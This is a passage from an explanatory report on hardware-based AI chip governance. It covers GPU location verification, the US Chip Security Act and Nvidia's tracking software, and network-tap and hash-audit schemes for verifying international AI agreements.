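Having the GPU sign may not require a new chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Petrie says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. Changing a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years, but one IAPS estimate was that location checks could be switched on in as little as six months. IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100–500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total, which is very little compared with the value of the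 chips. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on H100 chips, which may or may not have been the prototype that Longview described.

Someone might steal a key stored inside a GPU, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by measurable differences in its hardware instead. Happel founded the enclosure company TamperSec, and here a hardware specialist is reworking the weakest point of a policy proposal. In small tests, their method recognised the same GPU again with up to 100% accuracy, but the fingerprint must also be hard for an owner to imitate with another device.

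### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the sponsor of the Senate version. According to Legis1, the original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, beginning with location verification.

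Later drafts gave exporters more ways to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July of that year, listed these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a company with US headquarters that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
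- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have to require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that allows reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law.

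Those words turn an engineering judgement into a legal one. If officials decide that the GPU cannot yet sign replies securely, they could accept audits and paperwork instead, and an exporter might then comply without adding anything to a chip.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a practical concern, as the smuggler showed by fooling inspectors in Malaysia before sending the chips to China. Repeated pings would make that trick harder, because the chips would have to keep responding from Malaysia after the inspectors had left. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence.

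The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. The office does not count new conditions on export licences as mandates, so its estimate largely leaves out what exporters would spend on landmarks or software.

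By July 2026 the bill had a likely route into law. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Senate's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, would include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

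Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and leaders of both chambers had already agreed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was still due on 4 December, and the Act was not yet law. A day later, McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress would probably pass the three measures by the end of the year.

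### Who advised on the bill

The best-documented technical advice came from Nvidia. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on technical questions and reacted to the tracking requirement with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' request to confirm the account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

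Both statements could be true if Nvidia can build the feature but the industry as a whole cannot promise that it will resist attack. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, was also giving a second-hand account. Neither Nvidia nor the association seems to have published measurements that would settle the matter.

Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in support of the bill. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. They argued that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets, whereas the Semiconductor Industry Association feared lost exports. There seems to be no public record of independent hardware security engineers advising the sponsors, so their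 influence on the text is unknown.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia's public slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry has a technical basis, because attackers could target any feature that lets an outsider command a chip. Foreign customers also may not want hardware that the US government could turn off.

Supporters answered that they didn't want any of those things either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a *geofence*, which would stop the chip from working outside a set area. Sending a signed reply to a ping does not stop the chip from working.

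This deals well with the kill switch. It also means the bill would not require the remote locking that Brass and Aarne foresaw, or the link to licensing that Longview suggested. But the Action Fund goes too far when it says the Act prohibits such features. The clause it quotes only stops officials from reading a requirement into the Act, so a manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The clause also covers only mechanisms that impair a chip, which spyware may not do. Whether location software counts as spyware depends on what else it collects and who receives the data.

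The same group notes that the US administration's AI plan called for exploring location verification, and that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, confirmed that work was under way.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia had already built location verification software while its trade association was doubting the idea. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose to install it as an update. It used the GPU's confidential computing features, Nvidia's trusted execution environment, so it could in principle avoid the first prototype's dependence on the CPU.

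Nvidia now offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that also monitors the health of GPUs and verifies their integrity cryptographically. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require *neoclouds* (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is a far larger trial than any outside group could run, but it covers only a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

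EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the method combines communication delays with *telemetry*, the operating data that servers send out, so it collects more than a ping would. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is well within Longview's range, but it would not always distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

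Commercial pressure may lead companies to adopt the tool when a voluntary update would not. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had begun requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

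A company that plans to smuggle chips has no reason to keep the software running, and a chip that stops reporting could be broken, in storage or in China. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It could first visit the sites where chips have stopped reporting, which is close to the use Brass and Aarne originally had in mind.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. McGuire adds that Huang said he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

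Senators wanted to know how many chips had reached Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China. According to McGuire, Huang answered evasively and the number remains unknown. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. A record of each chip's location would have helped, because it does not depend on every reseller reporting its sales.

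Location records would not have exposed everything that worried the committee. In the opening statement, Scott also complained that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every ping test because they are where they should be. Identifying their users requires customer records or checks on the work the chips are doing.

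Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three bills and wanted each exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The hearing strengthened the political case for tracking chips, but Huang's admission is not evidence that any particular tracking method works.

### What Nvidia's engineers could settle

Outside engineers can build landmarks, measure network delays and calculate how far away a chip could be. But they cannot easily find out how long a GPU's protected circuits take to sign a message, how much that time varies, or whether an owner could shorten it. Nvidia could measure this on its own chips and publish the figures. A millisecond of delay corresponds to 100 km, so the figures would show whether 32 km accuracy is realistic when a customer tries to cheat, or only when the customer is honest.

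Petrie had to infer from documentation that a suitable key exists. Nvidia's engineers know where each generation of chips stores its key, which firmware can use it, and whether the GPU can answer a landmark without trusting the CPU. They could also say which chips already abroad could gain the feature through an update. These answers would help lawmakers judge what is "feasible and appropriate" under the Act, but lawmakers have only a remembered conversation and a trade association's letter.

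The company also has data that no laboratory could reproduce. Its sales records could link a chip's identity to its first buyer, and its monitoring of 100,000 GPUs could show how often a chip that is where it should be fails to respond in time. The Commerce Department needs that rate to estimate how many false leads its ten additional employees would have to follow.

Nvidia's assurance that the key can resist theft would still not be enough, because the company sells the chips, runs the check and would lose sales if the check performed badly. Tests by outside attackers would be more credible, but the attackers would need chips to destroy and details of how the key is stored. They can already study Fleet Intelligence's open-source code, but it doesn't show how hard it is to extract the key from the chip.

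## Why did some teams move the checks from the chip to the cables around it?

Some teams moved their checks off the chip because a chip that two rival states both trust is very hard to make and to inspect. They instead treat the AI chips as untrusted and check the traffic going in and out of them. *Network taps*, which are devices on data cables, would copy or record this traffic for later checking. Taps can go into existing data centres, so nobody has to wait for new chips. But they are useful only if guards and inspectors make sure that no traffic bypasses them.

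Ben Harack of the Oxford lab and co-authors concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they described combined narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre for confidential computations. Some of the same people are pursuing both checks on the chip and checks on the cables. Gabriel Kulp, who worked on offline licensing in 2024, co-wrote another 2025 report that included network taps. Amodo Design, which received the largest flexHEG grant, now works on taps too.

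### The difficulty of sharing a chip

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) rely on an April 2026 survey of ways to verify a chip during design and manufacture, published the same month as their own paper. Ilhan, Withers, Gietz and Harack, who wrote the survey, conclude that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Hidden flaws can enter at several stages, and nobody can patch them once the chip is in use. This does not rule out a combination of techniques, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add protection, but they did not want their system to depend on that protection.

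Arms control is a discouraging precedent. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that Naci Cankaya wrote for MIRI in June 2026. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

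In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat current trusted execution environments (TEEs). TEE users also have to trust the manufacturer, and Cankaya thinks a rival state is unlikely to believe that a commercial supplier can resist foreign governments, let alone the supplier's own.

New chips would also take years to arrive. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, with parts that suppliers already sell. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He recommends that the field give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals could both trust.

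### A tap that neither side has to trust

Moving the check to a cable still leaves a problem of trust. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. The *verifier*, which does the checking, needs records that nobody has altered. The *prover*, which runs the data centre and has to show that it follows the rules, needs to know that the tap doesn't leak secrets.

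The fingerprinting paper's solution is to let each side watch the other's devices. Between them, its five authors list the training programme MATS, the Oxford lab, the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, the AI company Martian and RWTH Aachen University as affiliations, and one works independently. These affiliations do not show how much hardware experience each author had.

Their *Secure Gateway Device* sits on the link between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Every connection to the AI chips has to pass through it. It works as follows:

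1. Before any traffic arrives, the prover and the verifier each generate a random number and commit to it, so neither can change it after seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the prover has 1011 and the verifier has 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result alone.
2. When a packet of data arrives, the gateway overwrites the technical fields that its sender could have chosen freely. It uses the joint random numbers, or fixed values where those will do, and sends the packets on at regular intervals.
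3. A processor that the verifier relies on computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes, and nothing else, go to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre sends the prover an identical copy. The prover also has the original traffic, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the verifier received nothing more.
5. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

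The random numbers in step 1 have to be unpredictable because ordinary network security depends on some of those fields. If one side chose them alone, the other could not be sure they were random. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so the gateway does not have to wait for a new one with each packet.

Both sides have to trust the splitter in step 4, which is the simplest part. In one common type, the maker fuses two glass fibres so that light from one passes into both. The splitter has no software or circuits that could hide a flaw, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. The prover also controls a small relay that resends the hashes at regular intervals. The verifier has a splitter behind the relay to check that the prover has not changed the hashes.

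Only one side has to trust each processor here, because the other side can check its output, whereas both sides would have to trust a flexHEG's processor.

### From a hash to an audit

Nobody can recover the original data from a hash, so the verifier at first has only a long list of hashes. The prover stores the data and keeps an index of which requests and replies went into each hash. Later the verifier picks a hash and asks the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the same model on the same requests. If the replies produce the same hash, the verifier can accept that the data centre did the declared work.

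Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one *token*, a word or part of a word. A model writes one reply of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. To answer a challenge about the first hash, the prover has to supply both requests.

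The number of packets covered by each hash is a compromise. One hash per packet would require an enormous archive, while one hash per month would force the facility to repeat a month of work for a single check. Hashing very few packets together also makes it easier to guess the text behind a hash. The paper suggests sending at least ten tokens in each message, or putting about 100 packets into each hash.

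They calculated the storage needed in a worst case, where 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send every token separately, in about 200 bytes of data. The prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. On 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each, this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. That figure excludes servers, power and backup copies, but they expect that sensible data management could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

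They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than the team's time. One AI server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough. Much of the technology is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 programmable devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange, partly to meet financial regulations.

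The estimate is for a demonstration, not for a device that has survived attacks by a hostile state. The gateway had run only in a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at that speed, but the complete gateway still needed to be tested in hardware and attacked by specialists.

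### How much can leak

No one can guarantee that data leaves a building only through the tapped cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) therefore proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, copying it out would take about 3.5 years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

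This budget protects large files much better than small ones. At the same rate, a 1-megabyte document would leave in less than half an hour. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the main remaining risk is secret work that produces a very small result, and that the verifier would need other evidence of how the chips spend their time. The budget also assumes a guarded facility. MIRI's view that defenders can meet the budget comes from a three-week literature survey rather than a test.

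The checks leave a larger gap in the traffic that does pass through the gateway. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so a rerun may not reproduce a reply exactly. If the facility accepts small differences, part of each reply goes unchecked. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 megabits per second would go unchecked, which is 8,000 times the leak budget.

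They prefer to fix this by making the reruns exact, which the approach needs in order to meet its own standard. The prover would record details such as the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together, and the facility would then repeat the calculations in the same order. They cite DeepSeek's published software as evidence that a leading developer can get exactly repeatable results with little loss of speed.

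### MIRI's system overview and its readers

Someone must examine the evidence the gateway collects without exposing trade secrets. The fingerprinting paper would send the prover's data to a separate facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes keeping it in the prover's own data centre, in an isolated room with at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party supplies a third. Every cluster receives the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their results match.

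Rerunning a large model takes fast AI hardware, which is too complex for anyone to trust fully. The overview therefore pairs that hardware with a much simpler trusted device. The simple device sends the fast hardware a job, withholds the prover's claimed answer so that compromised hardware cannot just copy it, and then compares the two answers itself.

If the prover cannot supply data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the clusters' answers differ.

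The verifier needs to check only a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it. The chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 300 checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre, which is a large advantage over checking every chip.

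Cankaya published *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* to provoke corrections. MIRI's page for the overview lists finding out where researchers agree and disagree as one of its two main goals. The overview includes six sets of questions for readers, many of them outside a chip engineer's training, such as how much secret computing would defeat the purpose of a treaty and what can be learned from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections about handling a suspicious result.

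Cankaya thanked Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and Jonathan Ng for comments on version 0.1 but did not say what they had changed. In the public discussion of version 0.2, one reader argued that exact reruns would force developers to freeze all their software and slow down most AI work. Cankaya replied, citing his own tests, that common programs for *inference* (running a finished model) already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, in which each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya has suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

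Another reader objected that the scheme needs reliable chip tracking, since a state could otherwise build a data centre without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed but considered this mainly a political problem, outside the scope of the design.

Readers also worried about false alarms. The overview suggests using AI "inspector agents" to judge whether someone has used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. If the agents often raised false alarms, a state that had cheated could dismiss a correct alarm as another mistake. Cankaya had already identified this problem and called for an agreed procedure to separate faults from cheating. The comments cleared up an engineering question about inference, but nobody proposed such a procedure, so the hardest diplomatic question remained open.

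Cankaya is also the first author of the fingerprinting paper and wrote MIRI's post on the leak budget, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if separate teams had written them. When he reviewed a popular explanation of the approach, *If you can't trust then verify*, he asked its author to stress that the approach was a proposal and that many parts still needed extensive work.

### Measuring the traffic without reading it

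A simpler method is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. During training, copies of a model must keep sharing updates, whereas during inference each copy can answer requests alone. The idea comes from RAND's 2024 "fixed set" proposal, but the limit can be in the network instead of the chip.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. In one comparison, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. Text and video generation stayed well below it, while image generation came closer, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. The limit also withstood a test with a training method that communicates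 much less often.

Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the traffic limit even when the user was complying, so a real system would need an exception for loading. The prototype also used only four GPUs, a very small sample of a large data centre. Its monitoring software ran on the prover's own servers, so the experiment tested whether traffic volume distinguishes training from inference, but not whether a verifier could trust the readings. Taps could supply more trustworthy readings, and they also record what the chips sent, which a volume limit does not check.

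### Amodo's pilot

Amodo has gone furthest towards a working system. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The recomputation uses DiFR, a published method that checks a model's recorded output while allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power measurements and ways to prove that an owner has wiped a machine's memory. In June 2026 it published notes on verification algorithms for both inference and training.

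Training is harder for the taps as well as for the algorithms. A cluster that serves customers can work in separate groups of a few hundred chips that exchange only modest traffic with the outside. A training run may use the whole cluster, so the verifier has to draw the boundary around all of it or tap the very fast links inside. Cankaya notes that taps at one level of a network miss the traffic below it, so taps between racks do not record what chips in the same rack send each other. Amodo is investigating whether a passive splitter leaves enough light for the fastest links to work reliably. If it does not, taps may be practical only at the edge of the data centre.

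Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that both Amodo and Ulyssean, which built an earlier prototype in 2025, have working physical taps. Amodo's essay does not include results from its pilot. *Fides*, an open-source project building a software version of a packet-hashing tap, cites a status report in which Amodo rated only four of the 17 necessary pieces of engineering as active.

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a harder test. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team will try to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and will publish the results, including failures. Amodo Design also asks companies and governments which claims they most need to verify, because some tools can check only one claim. Its engineers can build a device that distinguishes training from inference, but they cannot settle whether a treaty should depend on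 that distinction.

### Guards, inspectors and a security standard

Unlike a flexHEG, a tap cannot stop a forbidden computation. It only records evidence, which a verifier may not examine until months later. Any penalty then depends on governments.

The approach also depends heavily on people at the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the equipment they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. The prover could require inspection teams to include people from different backgrounds, who would watch each other as well as the equipment.

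Taps remove the need to trust the chip, but they require more inspection. The difference may be smaller than it appears, since early flexHEGs would have needed some inspections too. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build hardware that can resist a highly capable state when left unguarded. But a state would have to let foreign inspectors, or people they trust, into some of its most sensitive buildings, and better engineering cannot make it agree to that.

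Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, has proposed treating verifiability as a security property of the whole data centre, possibly through the Security Level 5 (SL5) standard. SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting AI models. An SL5 site would already need guards, controlled access and tight limits on outgoing data. Its owner would have reasons to pay for these even without a treaty, and taps could then be a fairly small addition.

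A security standard like SL5 protects a site's owner from outsiders, but a treaty verifier also needs protection from the owner, who normally hires the guards, lays the cables and decides who may enter. For an SL5 site to serve a treaty, the other side would need a role in all three.

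## Where did engineers and policy researchers misunderstand each other?

Engineers and policy researchers have often used the same words to mean different things, especially when they called a mechanism secure or said that it already existed. They have also disagreed about how long the work would take, how exact a rule must be before anyone can build it, and who has to trust the finished device. Neither of the 2024 workshops seems to have published a record of its discussions, so most of the evidence comes from comparing documents. Later papers cleared up some misunderstandings. Clearer explanations would not end other disputes, which are about whether to build these mechanisms at all.

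### Who wrote the main papers

Ansari, who works in the University of Chester's computing and engineering school, complained in April 2026 that the literature on hardware governance is "almost entirely written by policy researchers, legal scholars, and political scientists", while engineers who write about hardware security rarely consider governance.

The author lists only partly support this. The January 2024 CNAS report came from think tanks. The August 2024 interim report on flexHEGs by Petrie and colleagues lists a think tank and the British research agency ARIA as affiliations, but no chip company or hardware laboratory. RAND's January 2024 report is harder to classify, because a policy institute published it but its first author, Gabriel Kulp, went on to build prototypes.

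The paper by O'Gara and colleagues is the clearest exception, since eight of its ten authors list a university affiliation and several specialise in attacking and protecting hardware. Ansari's 49 references include neither this paper nor the engineering volume of the flexHEG study. Missing the engineering volume led Ansari to write, mistakenly, that nobody had yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne had estimated the loss from encryption, a large part of the total, in 2025.

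The complaint about engineers is better supported. Two of the hardware specialists who wrote the 2025 paper also organised the 2026 seminar in Japan, and its programme covered governance mechanisms in a single sentence. A more serious gap is that neither O'Gara and colleagues nor the flexHEG authors list an affiliation with a company that designs leading AI chips, though engineers at those companies know the most about what the chips can already do.

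### "Secure" against whom

A cloud customer considers a trusted execution environment (TEE) secure if it stops the cloud company from reading the customer's data. But a governance mechanism has to keep reporting accurately even after its owner has had months to tamper with the chip in a laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers did not design the physical security of current TEEs for untrusted operators, or for use without inspections.

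Policy researchers had warned about this. CNAS said in its summary that commercial products typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari quotes a similar warning from RAND's report, that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". But earlier in the summary, CNAS says that much of the technology is already in wide use, and a busy official could easily remember only that.

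Petrie and Aarne later gave a more useful answer. They thought TEE-based software might be secure enough within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack it. It could also serve as a stopgap between countries while engineers developed better hardware, especially if inspectors added seals and sensors and intelligence agencies looked for cheating.

The flexHEG documents contain a second confusion, about states as attackers. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* asked for a device with "no technically viable means to bypass the check" unless the attacker ruined the chip. In its call for the same kind of device, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for robustness "even from state-level adversaries", but explained in the next sentence that a state might still succeed, as long as the attack was too expensive to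 repeat. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so a state that had to carry out a costly and unreliable operation on each one would unlock too few to build a cluster.

These are different engineering targets. To meet the memo's target, a team has to prevent every break-in. To meet the fund's, it has to keep one break-in from making the next one cheaper, and even a strong enclosure does not guarantee that. For example, a designer could encrypt a chip's firmware with the key from a PUF enclosure, so that the chip would not start once someone had cut the enclosure open. But Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated attacker could run all the chips it had opened after obtaining the firmware just once, perhaps from a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer.

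How well the fund's reasoning applies also depends on the rule. It suits licences much better than cluster limits, because an owner has to defeat a licence on every chip but might get around a cluster limit by compromising a few.

Ansari would accept a lower standard, tamper evidence. Under this standard, companies and non-state groups should find cheating more expensive than compliance, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces. Inspectors could find the traces by examining the hardware, cutting sample chips open or comparing the chips on site with a register. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material with inspections, surveillance and environmental samples. Ansari cites CNAS in support, so the engineer and the policy researchers agree here. But tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors can get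 in and discover the tampering in time.

The two groups have largely agreed on written definitions. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-respondent separately, though they say that some research will need stricter definitions that account for each party's goals. Petrie and colleagues still used the ambitious wording in April 2025. They wrote in their summary that flexHEGs would have to withstand tampering by states, but did not include the fund's explanation of what that meant. They did warn that early versions might have to compromise on security.

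### Features that already exist

Performance counters are the best example of a feature that exists but doesn't do what governance requires. According to Ansari, RAND's report noted that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and suggested adding logic to cap these counts at limits set by a licence. A policy reader could take this to mean that manufacturers had already built the meter and only needed to make it enforce a rule.

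But users can reset these counters, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. For governance, that is like an electricity meter with a reset button on the customer's side. A secure counter would have to block resets except at permitted times, such as when a licence is renewed. It would also need a protected path to the part of the chip that signs the report, or an owner could alter the reading on the way.

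This misunderstanding seems to be over. Working with hardware specialists may have helped, since Kulp was first author of RAND's report and one of three lead authors on the paper that spelled out the problem. But nobody seems to have published a working secure meter for an AI chip yet.

Ansari's feasibility ratings suggest how often the same problem arises elsewhere. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs): deployable now (TRL 7–9), near-term (4–6), in need of research and development (2–3) and speculative (1). Nine of the 20 have two ratings, often because a version for cooperative users is more mature than one that can resist cheating. These are six of them:

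| Mechanism | More mature version | Less mature version |
|---|---|---|
| Telling AI training from other work | Deployable now, with cooperative users | Near-term, against users who disguise their work |
| Monitoring power use | Deployable now, for rough detection | Near-term, for identifying AI work |
| Location checks | Near-term, with software that times replies | Needs research, with strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
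| Remote attestation | Near-term, using commercial TEEs | Needs research, against determined attackers |
| Limits on networking | Near-term, in equipment outside the chip | Speculative, on the chip |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable now, as reports to a regulator | Needs research, if the chip enforces them |

Ansari classed on-chip meters, cryptographic proofs of training, flexHEGs and off-switches as research-stage, and a training run that could start only with several governments' digital signatures as speculative. Ansari's main conclusion was that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, though physical inspection is an important exception.

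Ansari's ratings are one person's reading of published work, and some look doubtful. Ansari considered rough power monitoring deployable now but found no study of how often it raises false alarms. The rating for location software was already out of date, because Reuters had reported Nvidia's demonstration four months earlier. Nvidia now runs software that can check location on more than 100,000 GPUs, which would put location software in Ansari's top group, at least for owners who cooperate.

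Readiness ratings also depend on whether they cover the components or the complete system. The memo rated the components of a flexHEG between TRL 2 and 6, while Ansari rated the complete system at 2 or 3. Both could be right, since engineers can have a good tamper sensor and a good processor long before they have a device that combines them.

### Years of work and legal deadlines

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with "as little as 18 months of involved technical effort", but that it could take up to four years. According to Ansari, the full report allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms had started immediately, the whole process would have taken five and a half to eight years, ending between mid-2029 and the beginning of 2032.

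This is an estimate of how long the work will take once chip firms commit to it, but a policymaker could easily mistake it for a forecast of when the mechanisms will be ready. No chip firm seems to have announced that it is building the security module that CNAS proposed. Ansari still used the same figures 27 months later. If firms committed in April 2026, those figures would put completion between late 2031 and spring 2034.

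Governments can require new features most easily while a few firms make all the advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. If so, the mechanisms might be ready just as governments lose the power to require them.

Much depends on the CNAS estimate, which the forum essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* calls the best expert forecast its author found. The essay's citation adds no independent evidence. Petrie and Aarne provide a partial check, because their own total for a new chip, 3.7 to 7.9 years, is similar. But Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, so their figure for the design work is not much more reliable than CNAS's.

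Lawmakers have worked with shorter timelines. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes two phases in the Chip Security Act. The first would require location checks within 180 days. In the second, the Commerce and Defense departments would assess further features, such as tamper protection or a way to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years.

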